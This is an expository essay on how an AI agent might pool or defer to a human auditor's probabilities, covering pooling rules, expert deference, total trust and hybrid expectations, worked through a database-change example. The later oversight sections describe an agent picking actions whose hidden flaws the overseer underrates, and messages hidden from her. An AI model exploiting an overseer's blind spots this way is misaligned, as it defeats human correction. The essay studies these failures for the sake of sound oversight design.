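If an agent's credences can change without an observation, developers could in principle correct it on any proposition. They could give it virtual evidence that a loss is coming, or feedback about how to think, such as virtual evidence that its way of estimating permission risks is unreliable. A standard Bayesian agent learns from a fixed stream of observations and has no obvious way to use such a message unless it has a model of the people sending it.

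The objection is that the message still has to arrive through some channel, and something has to turn it into a likelihood ratio. Suppose the auditor says that her finding is four times as probable if a loss is coming as it is otherwise. If the agent applies the 4 as given, whoever can write to the channel controls its credences, because virtual evidence on a fine enough partition can produce any change except raising a probability from zero. If the agent instead applies a 2 because this auditor tends to exaggerate, it is using a model of the auditor. It could then treat her message as an observed event and condition on it in the usual way.

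Virtual evidence does require fewer numbers, because the agent needs only one ratio for the message it received, not a probability for every message the auditor might have sent. But that ratio still has to reflect everything the agent's designers believe about the auditor's reliability.

### Three pooling rules

Auditors seldom speak in likelihood ratios. This one gave a probability, and the agent needs some way to merge it with its own. Statisticians call such a method a pooling rule. If P is the agent's probability of loss and Q is the auditor's, the three main rules with equal weights are:

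- linear pooling: (P + Q) / 2
- geometric pooling: √(PQ) / [√(PQ) + √((1 − P)(1 − Q))]
- multiplicative pooling, or upco: PQ / [PQ + (1 − P)(1 − Q)]

The denominators in the last two formulas make the probabilities of loss and no loss sum to 1. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the two parties' odds, and geometric pooling takes the square root of that product.

| Rule | New credence in loss | Value of going ahead | Agent's choice |
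|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | −0.25 | hold back |
| Geometric | 0.214 | −0.07 | hold back |
| Multiplicative | 0.069 | 0.66 | go ahead |

Linear and geometric pooling always give a result between the two inputs, and both allow unequal weights. For example, the agent might trust the auditor somewhat less than itself and give her a weight of 0.4. Linear pooling then gives 0.22, above the threshold of 0.2, while geometric pooling gives 0.185, below it. So the agent's choice can depend on which pooling method its designers picked, even when they agree on how far to trust the auditor.

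Multiplicative pooling treats any probability below one half as evidence against a loss, so it combines two such reports into a result lower than either. This makes it a poor rule for rare events. Suppose the agent and the auditor both know only that 5% of changes lose data. Multiplicative pooling then puts the probability of loss at about 0.3%, because it counts the rarity of losses twice. The other two rules leave it at 5%.

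With linear pooling, unlike the other rules, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probability each party gives that event. The agent can average 0.10 and 0.40 without asking how the auditor divides up the remaining possibilities. According to *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), when there are more than two possible worlds, linear rules are the only ones that have this property and also keep any opinion that everyone shares. The theorem also requires the weights to be the same for every event, so the agent can't give the auditor more weight on permissions than on scripts. If it did, its pooled probabilities might not sum to 1.

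### Shared and private information

Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be a fair way to represent a group's opinions but can't be justified as a way of making good use of evidence. They recommend one of the other two rules for that purpose, depending on whether the parties' opinions rest on the same information.

If the agent and the auditor both see a failed test run, the pooled probability of a loss should be the same whether they update on the failure before or after pooling. Suppose their initial probabilities of a loss are 0.10 and 0.40, and the failure is three times as probable if a loss is coming as if not. Geometric pooling gives 0.45 either way. Multiplicative pooling gives 0.18 if they pool first but 0.40 if they update first, because it then counts the test twice.

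Now suppose only the auditor sees the test. The final probability should be the same whether she updates before pooling or shares the test result afterwards. Multiplicative pooling gives 0.18 both ways. Geometric pooling gives 0.45 if she shares the result after pooling, but 0.32 if she updates beforehand, because the square root then weakens her private evidence. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules handle private information consistently in this sense.

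For an agent built on a language model, this distinction is hard to apply. The agent may have been trained on much of what its auditor has read, including the same manuals and published accounts of database failures. Geometric pooling is the better choice if their opinions differ only because they interpret this shared material differently. But the auditor may have seen a log that the agent hasn't, and the agent may have examined the script more closely than she has.

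Suppose the agent and the auditor both got a prior of 0.05 from their common reading, and the rest of their evidence is private and independent. Both then find signs of danger. Geometric pooling gives 0.214, which is lower than the auditor's own figure and so wastes evidence. Multiplicative pooling gives 0.069 because it counts the shared prior twice. Correcting for this double-counting gives 0.585. Geometric pooling still leads to the right action here, but the plain multiplicative rule does not.

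The correction depends on how well the agent knows what it and the auditor have in common. Dietrich and List warn that multiplying also gives wrong results when private information is correlated. For example, an agent and an auditor who learned to read log entries from the same manual may misread different entries in the same way. If a second auditor has talked to the first, two of the three parties share information that the third lacks, and neither simple rule fits. An agent generally has no list of the documents it trained on, so it can't easily tell which of these situations it is in.

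### Averaging and conditioning

Philosophers who favour averaging usually have a different situation in mind. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a well-known example in which five friends split a restaurant bill. One works out that each share is $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Both saw the same bill, so at least one of them made a mistake, and neither has reason to think it was the other. On the equal weight view, each should now regard the two answers as equally likely to be right. An agent and an auditor who had read the same script equally carefully would be in a similar position.

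Critics reply that the evidence sometimes settles who is wrong. In another example that Elkin and Pettigrew discuss, a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4. The denial is evidence about the colleague but hardly any evidence about arithmetic. A pooling rule whose only inputs are the two probabilities cannot make this distinction.

Averaging has a more serious problem when the parties have different information. Bradley reports that he proved in 2007 that if an agent uses the same weights for every proposition, averaging agrees with conditioning only when the opinions of all but one of the experts are unrelated to the truth. There would then be little point in consulting those experts.

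His newer paper gives an example. Anne has observed that A is true, and Bob has observed that B is true. Each gives a probability of 0.1 to A and B both being true. Anne gives her remaining 0.9 to A being true without B, and Bob gives his remaining 0.9 to B being true without A. Someone who knows what each of them observed should be certain that A and B are both true. Any weighted average of their probabilities for this is 0.1. Geometric and multiplicative pooling both give it a probability of 1, because it is the only possibility to which both people give a positive probability.

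Steele (2012), in *Testimony as evidence*, at first defends averaging against Bradley's earlier result. The defence depends on interpreting the weights very carefully, and Steele then asks what role the weights in any such shortcut should play. Linear averaging in its standard form does not fit this role. According to Bradley, one of Steele's suggestions was to let the weights vary from one set of possibilities to another. Bradley replies that the example of Anne and Bob is still a problem, because weights for the four combinations of A and B also fix the weights for A alone and for B alone. He concludes that averaging can work for at most one proposition at a time.

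He then shows that it fails there as well. Suppose an agent shares a prior with two experts who have learned different things, and would adopt either one's probability if it heard only that one. After the first expert reports x, the agent expects its final credence, once it has heard the second, to be x on average. This is conservation of expected evidence again. If the final credence is a weighted average of the two reports, the agent must also expect the second report to be x on average. The same holds with the experts exchanged. Calling the reports X and Y, it follows that the expected values of XY, X² and Y² are all equal, so

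E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] − 2E[XY] + E[Y²] = 0.

The two experts must therefore always say the same thing. Averaging with fixed weights agrees with conditioning only when there is nothing to average.

The agent can be one of the two experts, so the proof applies to an agent and an auditor who share a prior but have different evidence. It doesn't apply to parties with different priors, and Bradley leaves open what people with the same evidence and equal judgement should do. He adds that the usual geometric rules have the same problem, and that more general versions of all these rules may avoid it, though this is unsettled.

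### The order of reports

Pettigrew and Weisberg judge pooling rules by how they work with Jeffrey's rule. They pool the two probabilities for one proposition, then use Jeffrey's rule to adjust the other probabilities. The order in which someone hears two opinions on different subjects shouldn't normally matter.

In their example, a reader is 40% confident that Candidate X will win an election, and then finds a columnist who says 80%. Splitting the difference gives 60%, while multiplicative pooling gives about 73%. A second columnist gives a 60% chance to a candidate for a different seat. The reader thinks the two results are connected. Before reading either column, they give a 30% chance that both candidates win, 10% that only X does, 20% that only the second candidate does and 40% that neither does. With multiplicative pooling, the reader ends up at 76% for X and 72% for the second candidate,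 whichever column they read first. With linear pooling, the second candidate's chances end up at 59% if the reader starts with the column about X, and 63% if they start with the other. The order doesn't matter in multiplicative pooling because each report multiplies the four probabilities by fixed numbers.

Their theorem says that multiplicative pooling is the only rule that guarantees this, provided the rule also meets four conditions:

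- Monotonicity: if the other party reports one half, a higher starting credence leads to a higher result.
- Uniformity preservation: two credences of one half combine to one half.
- Continuity: the result doesn't jump as one of the inputs gradually approaches a value.
- Symmetry: exchanging the two parties' probabilities makes no difference.

Half of the theorem, that multiplicative pooling does not depend on order, was already known in another form. In 1978, Hartry Field proposed a rule for learning from sensory experience. A number β represents how strongly an experience supports E, and the credence in E moves from P to βP / (βP + 1 − P). This multiplies the odds of E by β, so it is a virtual-evidence update. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that Field's rule becomes multiplicative pooling if β is the other party's odds. An agent that pools multiplicatively therefore treats the auditor's final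 odds of 2:3 as if they were the likelihood ratio of her evidence.

That would be right if the auditor had started at one half, as uniformity preservation in effect assumes. Pettigrew and Weisberg defend the condition by saying that two empty heads are no better than one. But for a rare event such as data loss, a credence of one half is already alarming, and someone who holds it has probably seen some evidence. A rule that divides out a prior of 0.05 combines two reports of one half into 0.95. It also gives the same result in any order, because each report multiplies the odds by a fixed number. The theorem excludes this rule because it violates uniformity preservation, although it may suit the database case better.

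Pettigrew and Weisberg call symmetry perhaps the theorem's most restrictive condition, because one party is often more competent or better informed. Their argument applies to parties who are equal in both respects. For unequal parties, multiplicative pooling may or may not be appropriate, though they take the theorem as a sign that a weighted version could be. Without symmetry, independence of order is easy to achieve, for example by ignoring every report. An auditor who has read the permissions log is better informed than the agent on the point at issue, so the theorem does not show that the agent should multiply 0.10 and 0.40.

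### Pooling beliefs about failure rates

The rules work much better when the overseer reports more than one number. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* gives an example in which two people watch separate tosses of a coin, then share their probabilities for every possible bias of the coin rather than for the next toss. If they started with the same prior, geometric pooling is equivalent to conditioning on half of their combined data. For example, if one saw 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other saw 30 in 100, the pooled opinion is the one that 50 heads in 100 would have produced. If the shared prior was also uniform, multiplicative pooling is equivalent to conditioning on all the data, 100 heads in 200 tosses.

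The same applies to database changes. Suppose again that the agent has seen 10 losses in 100 changes and the auditor 40 in 100 others, and that both began by treating every failure rate as equally probable. Their probabilities that the next change loses data are 0.108 and 0.402. Multiplying these together, doing the same for their probabilities of no loss, and rescaling the two products to sum to 1 gives a 0.075 probability of loss. If the auditor instead shares her probabilities for all the possible failure rates, and the agent multiplies them by its own and rescales, the result is 0.252, which matches the combined record of 50 losses in 200 changes. The auditor can convey this distribution with two numbers, so the improvement takes little more effort than sharing a single probability.

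The example also shows that linear averaging can come close to conditioning, although Bradley's proof rules out exact agreement. The average of 0.108 and 0.402 is 0.255, which is very close to the 0.252 that conditioning gives. The error is small when the two records are separate and equal in size, but it can be large when their sizes differ. If the auditor has seen only 2 losses in 5 changes, her probability is 0.429, and a plain average with the agent's gives 0.268. The probability from the combined record is only 0.121, so an agent that used the plain average would reject a change it should make. Weighting each probability by the size of the record behind it brings the average down to 0.123.

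When the priors differ, geometric pooling blends them along with the evidence, so an agent that wants only the auditor's evidence takes on part of her prior as well. The loss of data also grows with the number of parties, and with fifty, geometric pooling is equivalent to using one fiftieth of the combined data.

This loss is worth accepting because people often consult each other more than once. Suppose two people toss a coin once each, pool, toss again and pool again. The first sees heads and then tails, and the second sees tails twice. Together they have seen one head in four tosses. With multiplicative pooling, they end up as if they had seen two heads in six, because it counts the first round's tosses twice. Geometric pooling keeps the proportion at one in four, but with only the confidence that two tosses would justify.

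An agent that can query its auditor at any time can make the same error. Suppose she reports 0.60 and the agent pools multiplicatively. Its credence in loss rises from 0.10 to 0.14, which is still low enough for it to go ahead. If it asks twice more and she repeats the same number, its credence rises to 0.20 and then to 0.27, and it holds back, even though she has given it no new information since her first answer.

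## Deferring to the overseer as an expert

If the agent simply takes over the auditor's number, repetition does no harm, because hearing 0.40 a second time leaves its credence at 0.40. Deference in this strong sense is a condition on the agent's credences before the auditor speaks. For every number x,

P(loss, given that the auditor's credence in loss is x) = x.

An agent that meets this condition moves from 0.10 to 0.40 when it hears the report, so it holds back.

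The condition also requires that the reports the agent expects average 0.10, its present credence, by conservation of expected evidence. For example, it might expect a report of 0.40 with probability 0.1 and a report of about 0.067 with probability 0.9. If it knows that this auditor never reports less than 0.25, it can't defer to her and also keep its credence at 0.10 until she reports. If developers told it to copy every report without changing its prior, a bookie could profit from the foreseeable changes in its credence.

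### Experts and gurus

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) calls an advisor treated in this way an expert. His example is a weather forecaster. Someone who adopts the forecaster's probability of rain defers to her information, since she knows everything relevant that they know and more. They also defer to her judgement, which is the way she forms opinions from that information.

The two can come apart. Suppose the forecaster puts the probability of rain at 5%, but her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. He may still think her judgement is better than his. He should then adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, and Elga calls an advisor treated like this a guru. If Q stands for the advisor's credences and X for one's own extra information, the two definitions are:

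- expert: P(H, given that the advisor has credences Q) = Q(H)
- guru: P(H, given that the advisor has credences Q) = Q(H given X)

The difference matters for an agent that has read logs the auditor hasn't. Suppose the agent learns from one log that the permissions are right. If the auditor's 0.40 consists of 0.08 for the script and 0.32 for the permissions, her credence in loss given the log is 0.08/0.68, or 0.12, and the agent should go ahead. If it consists of 0.32 for the script and 0.08 for the permissions, her credence given the log is 0.32/0.92, or 0.35, and the agent should hold back. An agent that treated her as an expert would hold back in both cases.

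The agent can't tell from the report of 0.40 which case it is in. It could show her the log and ask again, and once she had read everything it had, it could treat her as an expert. But an agent can read far more than an auditor has time for, so it will often have to guess how she would interpret an entry. Suppose she would consider some entry twice as probable if the change is safe than if it isn't, which would lower her credence from 0.40 to 0.25. The agent considers the same entry three times as probable if the change is safe. If it applies its own ratio to her odds, it gets 0.18 and goes ahead, but it is no longer deferring to her judgement, even though it started from her number.

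Elga thinks experts and gurus are both rare. He would believe a forecaster who was confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude she was crazy. Also, nobody can be certain that they have picked a good advisor.

An agent with such doubts can take a stronger warning less seriously. Suppose it is 95% sure that the auditor examined the right script. It would adopt her number if she did and stay at 0.10 if she didn't. It thinks a report of 0.40 is equally likely either way, so hearing 0.40 raises its credence in loss to 0.385. But it expects a report of 0.99 for only one change in a thousand if she has the right script, and for one in ten if she has the wrong one. Hearing 0.99 therefore makes it suspect a mistake, and its credence in loss rises only to 0.24. Its reasoning is sound if its assumptions about the auditor are, but its response to the most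 serious warnings now depends on those assumptions.

### Experts who doubt their own expertise

Strong deference has a further problem when the expert is unsure of being the expert. Suppose the agent wants to defer to whichever of two auditors, Ana and Ben, is better informed. Ana thinks there is a 0.8 probability that she is and a 0.2 probability that Ben is. If the agent supposes that Ana is better informed, it must give that claim a probability of 1, so it can't adopt all of Ana's credences, which include a probability of 0.8 for the same claim.

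*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert like Ana modest. It uses the name Reflection for the rule that, given the expert's credences, one should adopt all of them. Nobody can follow this rule and also think the expert might be modest.

A popular repair, New Reflection, treats the expert much like a guru. The agent adopts the credences Ana would have if she learned that she was the expert. This removes the contradiction, but it allows an agent to defer to someone it knows to be wrong. Suppose the agent's credence in data loss is 0.5, and it knows that the expert's is 0.2 if data will go missing and 0.8 if it won't. If the expert learned which of these credences was the expert's, she would know whether data would go missing, and so would the agent, so New Reflection is satisfied. Yet the expert always gives the false answer the higher credence, so if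 she had to bet at even odds, she would lose every time.

### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring, for any decision, that it be made with her probabilities instead of one's own. Let S be the policy of choosing whichever option looks best by the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be. The agent values the expert if, for every set of options and every option O in it,

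E(S) ≥ E(O),

where E is the agent's own expectation. The payoffs are also the agent's, so the expert supplies only probabilities.

They then give a condition on opinions alone, which they call total trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t.

If X is 1 when data goes missing and 0 otherwise, an estimate of X is the probability of this loss. If the agent learns that the auditor's probability is at least 0.4, its own must then be at least 0.4 too.

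Dorst and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many possible worlds, an agent values an expert exactly when it totally trusts her. To see why valuing her requires total trust, suppose that trust fails, so that for some X and t the agent expects X to be below t even when the expert's estimate is at least t. If the choice is between X and a fixed amount just below t, the expert takes X whenever her estimate is at least t. The agent expects more from the fixed amount in those cases, so it would rather take that amount itself than let the expert choose.

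Total trust allows the expert to be modest. Suppose the agent's credence that data will be lost is 0.5, and the expert's is 0.8 if data will be lost and 0.1 if it won't. She is modest because she isn't sure which of these credences is her own. With the payoffs of the database case, the agent would hold back and get 0 if it decided for itself. If it let her decide, she would hold back when there would be a loss and go ahead otherwise, which is worth 0.5 on average. But if the agent learned that her credence was 0.8, it would become certain of a loss instead of adopting 0.8 as its own credence.

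In this example, the agent expects the auditor's credence to average 0.45, not 0.5, so total trust is also less strict about what the agent can expect to hear. Total trust still requires the agent's credences to be a weighted average of those the agent thinks the expert might have. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.10 can't totally trust the auditor if it knows she never reports less than 0.25.

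An agent can follow the expert on every yes-or-no question and still have reason not to let the expert make all its decisions. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible worlds in which someone passes the threshold test for every proposition, and for every proposition conditional on another, but still should not let the expert decide whether to take a particular bet. The bet pays 29 in the first world and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert would take it under any credence function they might have, but under the person's own credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 its expected value is −0.26. The database agent also distinguishes three possibilities, so agreeing with its auditor about each of them and about loss in general would not show that it should let her choose.

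Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues show that a better expected Brier score, the average squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, isn't enough. Suppose 10% of changes destroy data. For 5% of changes, the auditor reports 0.90 and a loss always follows. For the rest she reports 0.22, though only about 5% of them destroy data. Her Brier score is 0.074, which is better than the 0.090 of an agent that always says 0.10. But both of her reports are above the threshold of 0.2, so she would never let a change go ahead. The agent would get nothing by letting her decide, compared with an average of 0.5 per change by deciding for itself.

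### Trust without copying

Most overseers deserve deference on some questions and not others. To allow for this, Dorst and colleagues restrict total trust to certain quantities and to decisions whose outcomes depend only on those quantities. Learning that the expert's estimate is at least t must then bring one's own estimate to t or above, and learning that it is at most t must bring one's own to t or below. With this restriction, total trust is weaker than Reflection even if the expert has no doubts about herself.

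For example, suppose the agent expects the following from an auditor over a thousand changes.

| Auditor's report | Changes | Losses | Agent's credence after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 220 | 55 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The agent's credence in data loss is 0.10 before the overseer reports. If she reports 0.75, the agent moves to 0.70, because she is slightly overconfident when she gives that number. The agent therefore does not reflect her opinion, which would mean moving to 0.75, but it totally trusts her about data loss. Of the 60 changes she rates at 0.75 or more, 45 destroy data, which is exactly 0.75, and every other threshold also passes the test.

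The agent would therefore rather use her probabilities than its own 0.10 for any bet on data loss. With the usual payoffs, it gets 0.5 per change by itself and 0.72 when she decides, because she lets only the 720 safe changes through.

The small disagreement at 0.75 matters only when it changes a decision. Suppose that going ahead with a change is worth 18 if no data goes missing and −7 if some does, so it is worthwhile when the probability of loss is below 0.72. Without the auditor's reports, the agent would go ahead with every change, averaging 15.50. The auditor would stop the 60 changes she rates at 0.75 or 1, averaging 15.545. An agent that updated its own credence on each report would stop only the ten changes certain to lose data, averaging 15.57. The agent therefore does better by adopting her probabilities than by keeping its earlier ones, and best by updating its own credences on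 her reports.

So total trust gives the agent a reason to let the auditor decide if it must choose before knowing what she thinks, but not a reason to copy her probability of 0.40 once it has heard it. Copying would be right only if the agent expected 40% of the changes she rates at 0.40 to destroy data.

### A developer and an auditor who disagree

An agent may have more than one overseer. Suppose the auditor says 0.40 and a developer says 0.15, and the agent would adopt either number if it heard only that one. *Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson 2026, *Australasian Journal of Logic*) reports two results that limit what the agent can do next.

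Dmitri Gallow proved in 2018 that no one can defer to each of two experts individually, think that they might disagree, and plan to adopt a fixed weighted average of their credences. Bradley's argument against averaging also proves this, because it shows that the two experts would always have to give the same number.

Snow Zhang's result covers any plan that puts the agent's credence strictly between two differing reports and keeps the shared number when the reports agree. It assumes that each overseer has only finitely many possible reports. To see why such a plan fails, suppose that 0.60 is the highest number either overseer could report. If the auditor reports 0.60, the agent's credence must be 0.60 before it hears from the developer. The developer can't report anything higher. If he sometimes reported something lower, the agent's credence would fall below 0.60 on those occasions and never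 rise above it, so its average would be below the required 0.60. He must therefore report 0.60 whenever she does, and she must whenever he does. The same argument then applies to the next number down, and so on, until it follows that the two overseers can never disagree.

Weatherson shows that the plan can work if there are infinitely many possible reports. In his example, three independent quantities, X, Y and Z, each follow the standard bell curve, and the question is whether their sum is positive. One expert knows X and the other knows X + Y, but which expert knows which was decided by a coin toss the listener hasn't seen. The listener should defer to whoever knows more, and can partly infer who that is from the two credences, since the better-informed expert's credence tends to be further from one half. The listener therefore averages the two credences, with weights that depend on what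 the experts report.

With the overseers' numbers, Weatherson's example gives a probability of about 0.195, so the agent would narrowly go ahead. The result is closer to 0.15 than to 0.40 because the event in that example has a prior probability of one half, and 0.15 is further from one half. If the sum instead has to exceed a level that it reaches only 10% of the time, the same two reports give 0.33, and the agent holds back. When losses are rare, a report of 0.40 is more surprising than one of 0.15, so it is more likely to come from the overseer who knows more.

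An agent can also escape Zhang's result by not always adopting the probability that the experts agree on. Suppose each of two overseers has independent evidence and reports either 0.40 or about 0.05. Each reports 0.40 for 60% of the changes that destroy data and 10% of those that don't. If the agent's prior is 0.10 and it hears only one report, it should adopt that probability. If it hears two different reports, it should move to 0.23. If both reports are 0.40, it should move to 0.80, because each overseer has found separate signs of danger. The agent can consistently defer to both overseers, but only if it knows how their evidence is related. It is then treating their reports as evidence, which requires a model of both overseers.

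Weatherson also shows that when there are infinitely many worlds, a listener can totally trust an expert without valuing them. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. Option i pays 2 to the power i if there are more than i tosses, and nothing otherwise. The chance of more than i tosses is 1 in 2 to the power i, so each option is worth 1 on average. Suppose that whenever the actual number of tosses is n, the expert learns only that there will be at least n. The expert can then rationally choose option n, which pays nothing because there are exactly n tosses. Following the expert therefore never pays anything, even though the listener totally trusts them. The example depends on unlimited payoffs and infinitely many options, and Weatherson accepts that such models may be of little use. It doesn't affect an agent choosing whether to run one database change.

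### Deference as belief revision

So far, deference has been a property of the agent's prior, so the prior has to cover every report the auditor might make. To avoid this, Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, proposes removing the report from the model and treating it as a condition that the agent's new credences must meet. The agent then changes its other credences as little as possible. When the auditor reports 0.40, the agent sets its credence in loss to 0.40 and uses Jeffrey's rule to update the rest.

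This approach can also handle conditional probabilities. In one of Roussos's examples, Eva has a 4% lifetime risk of ovarian cancer. Her doctor tells her that the risk is about 23% for people with a certain mutation, which one person in a thousand has. Eva adopts 23% as her credence in cancer given the mutation and doesn't change her credence that she has the mutation. Her overall credence in cancer rises only from 4% to 4.02%. Similarly, if an auditor says that half of all losses come from faulty scripts, the agent can assign 0.05 to each cause while keeping its 0.10 for loss.

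The simplification has a drawback when the agent knows something about the auditor or the change that she doesn't. When the agent replaces its credence in loss with her report, it also discards whatever it learned from the logs. If she reports 0.40 for every change, the agent can't notice, because its model doesn't include her reports as events. Roussos intends the method for experts good enough that evaluating them would make little difference.

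Deference of this kind also cannot settle disagreements between experts, as Roussos concludes. If the agent defers to the auditor and then to the developer, it ends up with a probability of 0.15 and goes ahead. In the other order, it ends up with 0.40 and holds back. Adopting the latest report is right when one person has changed her mind, but with two people it gives the decision to whoever speaks last.

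### When a human defers to an AI

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies total trust to a human's trust in an AI. In its model, a human who doesn't know an AI's exact credences decides whether to let it choose for her. If the AI shares her values and faces the same decisions, the equivalence proved by Dorst and colleagues applies directly, so she should be willing to hand over every decision only if she totally trusts the AI.

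The requirement is much stricter when the human and the AI have different values. Herrmann and colleagues assume that the AI is certain of its own credences and utilities, and that the range of possible acts is rich enough. They prove that the human should be willing to hand over every decision only if learning the AI's credences and utilities would align her preferences with the AI's, so that whenever she would then prefer one act to another, the AI does too.

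The human can accept more disagreement with the AI if she hands over only some decisions. In one of their examples, a human with a credence of 0.5 in rain will be offered a bet on it at an unknown price. The AI's credence is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks it is so underconfident that rain is certain if its credence is 0.6 and impossible if its credence is 0.4. Letting the AI decide is never worse for her than deciding by her own 0.5, whatever the price. But if a bet that pays 1 costs 0.9, an AI with a credence of 0.6 will turn it down, even though she would have accepted if she had known its credence.

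An accurate AI can be worth using even if its values are wrong. Suppose 83% of changes are certainly safe, 7% will certainly destroy data, and the other 10% have a 0.30 probability of doing so. Running a change is worth 1 to the human if it is safe and −4 if it destroys data, and not running it is worth 0. The AI can tell the three groups apart, but the human can't, so she puts the probability of loss at 0.10 for every change. If she runs them all, she gets 0.5 per change on average. An AI that shared her values would run only the safe changes and get her 0.83. An AI that valued a loss at −1 instead of −4 would also run the changes with a 0.30 risk and get her 0.78. This is still much better than deciding for herself, although she wouldn't want this AI to handle a job made up only of changes with a 0.30 risk.

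Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable AI may face different decisions than the human would, because it has options she lacks. She then has to compare how well she would do on her decisions with how well the AI would do on its own. The extra options can make a somewhat misaligned AI the better choice, or a well-aligned one the worse choice if they lead it into more dangerous situations.

### Reversing the roles

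The mathematics of the shared-values case also applies when an AI agent considers deferring to a human auditor. The agent's credences replace the human's, the auditor's replace the AI's, and total trust is still the condition for preferring the auditor's probabilities in every decision. Delegation can again be limited, so an agent can let an auditor decide about data loss without letting her decide how to write the script.

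The result about different values is harder to apply here. It assumes that whoever receives the decision knows their own credences and utilities exactly, which is less plausible for a human auditor than for the idealised AI in the model. It also concerns handing over the whole decision, whereas an agent that takes only a probability from its auditor still applies its own values to it. Deferring in this way can correct the agent's mistaken credences but not its mistaken values. For example, if the agent assigns a loss a utility of −1, it goes ahead at any probability below 0.5, so adopting the auditor's 0.40 would not stop it.

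The most important difference is that a human deciding whether to delegate to an AI relies on her own view of its reliability, while an agent deciding whether to defer to its auditor relies on its own view of her, which may contain the mistake she is trying to correct. For example, the agent that never considered wrong permissions, and so has a credence in loss of 0.022, can't totally trust the auditor if it is sure that she will report at least 0.05 whatever happens. By its own calculations, it would do better to make some decisions without her.

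## Acting on the overseer's probabilities while keeping one's own

To defer to the auditor, an agent has to believe that her probabilities are better than its own, and an agent with a faulty model may never believe this. Another approach changes how the agent chooses without changing its beliefs. The agent can still believe that the probability of data loss is 0.10, but it weighs the outcomes by the auditor's probabilities when it decides whether to run the change. People do this when they act for others. A stockbroker who expects a share to rise will still sell it for a client who expects it to fall.

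Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out a model of this kind in his 2016 post *Adequate oversight*. The agent often has to choose before it knows what the auditor thinks, so it uses its own probabilities to predict what she will find and her probabilities to value the action given that finding.

### The hybrid expectation

The value of an action is then a mixture of two people's expectations:

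value of action = sum over possible reports of (agent's probability of the report × overseer's expected value of the action, given the report).

Suppose the agent expects the auditor to report 0.02 with probability 0.7 and 0.40 with probability 0.3. By her probabilities, going ahead is worth 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.9 in the first case and −1 in the second. The agent can go ahead at once, or it can ask her first and hold back if she says 0.40:

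- acting at once: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.33
- asking first: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63

Asking is worth 0.30 more because it avoids the one case in which she would reject the change, so the agent should ask unless the delay would reduce that value by more than 0.30.

If asking the overseer is free, it can never look worse to the agent than acting at once. This follows from a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which Molinari explains in *Trust the Evidence* (2023). Good showed that someone who has a single probability for each proposition and maximises expected utility will never give anything up to avoid free evidence.

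The hybrid makes the most difference when the agent thinks the auditor is too cautious. Suppose it believes that data loss follows only 15% of the changes she rates at 0.40 and about 8% of those she rates at 0.02, so that its overall probability of data loss is 0.10. By its own probabilities, it would go ahead whatever she said. Asking and then obeying her would reduce the value of its choice from 0.50 to about 0.43, so an agent that used only its own probabilities wouldn't ask. An agent that uses the hybrid expectation still asks, because its doubts about her warnings affect only its predictions of what she will say. The hybrid also avoids the problem of fully updated deference, because an agent that was already certain she would say 0.40 would hold back without asking.

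The hybrid is an ordinary expectation under a single probability distribution that combines the agent's probability of each report with the auditor's probability of loss given that report. Its overall probability of loss is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.134. An agent that used this distribution for all its bets on data loss would behave exactly like one that began at 0.134 and adopted every report. A bookie could make a Dutch book against the agent only if the agent used 0.134 for some of these bets and its private 0.10 for others.

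### What the overseer has to know

This approach works well when the auditor knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Her estimate then already takes the agent's evidence into account, and if she and the agent also shared a prior, the hybrid expectation would equal the agent's own. With different priors, the two expectations can differ, in which case the agent defers to her.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent whose reward is the overseer's score. From the agent's point of view, maximising the score is the same as maximising real value if the score is an efficient estimate relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't predict which way the score is wrong. This condition can fail even if the overseer is more intelligent, because the agent may have had thoughts that the overseer did not.

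Arbital's first example is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The agent solves it and submits part of its solution. The overseer can also solve the puzzle but usually finds a different solution, so can't tell whether the agent's part belongs to a valid one. Similarly, the database agent may have read a log showing that the permissions are right. An auditor whose 0.40 came mostly from doubt about the permissions would want the agent to go ahead if she knew what the log showed, but an agent that used her 0.40 unchanged would hold back.

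The agent can fix this by showing her the log, just as it can submit the full Sudoku solution. Some facts are harder to show. In another of Arbital's examples, the overseer wants cat pictures with no hidden messages. A reply on the page points out that there may be a short proof that a picture is bad but no short proof that it is good. The overseer therefore has to get arguments against an action from the agent that chose it.

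An agent can also pick actions that the overseer will overrate. Suppose a hundred scripts look clean to the auditor, and two of them contain a flaw that she can't see and that will certainly destroy data. Her estimate of 0.02 is right for a script chosen at random. But the flawed scripts are the fastest, because they skip a check, and the agent chooses for speed. Even if the agent is nearly certain that the script it chose will destroy data, running it is worth 0.9 by her probabilities, so the agent runs it and gets −4. An agent that acted on its own probabilities would not have run the script, so here the hybrid does worse than ignoring the auditor.

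As a remedy, Arbital suggests letting the overseer see the agent's thought process as well as its action. She would then have all the agent's information, if she could understand how it thinks.

### Policy alignment

Abram Demski's online essay *Policy Alignment* takes the human's probabilities as the standard even for evidence that the human has never seen. Let e be everything the agent knows when it acts. The value of an action a is

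sum over worlds s of P_H(s, given that the agent does a whenever it knows e) × U_H(s),

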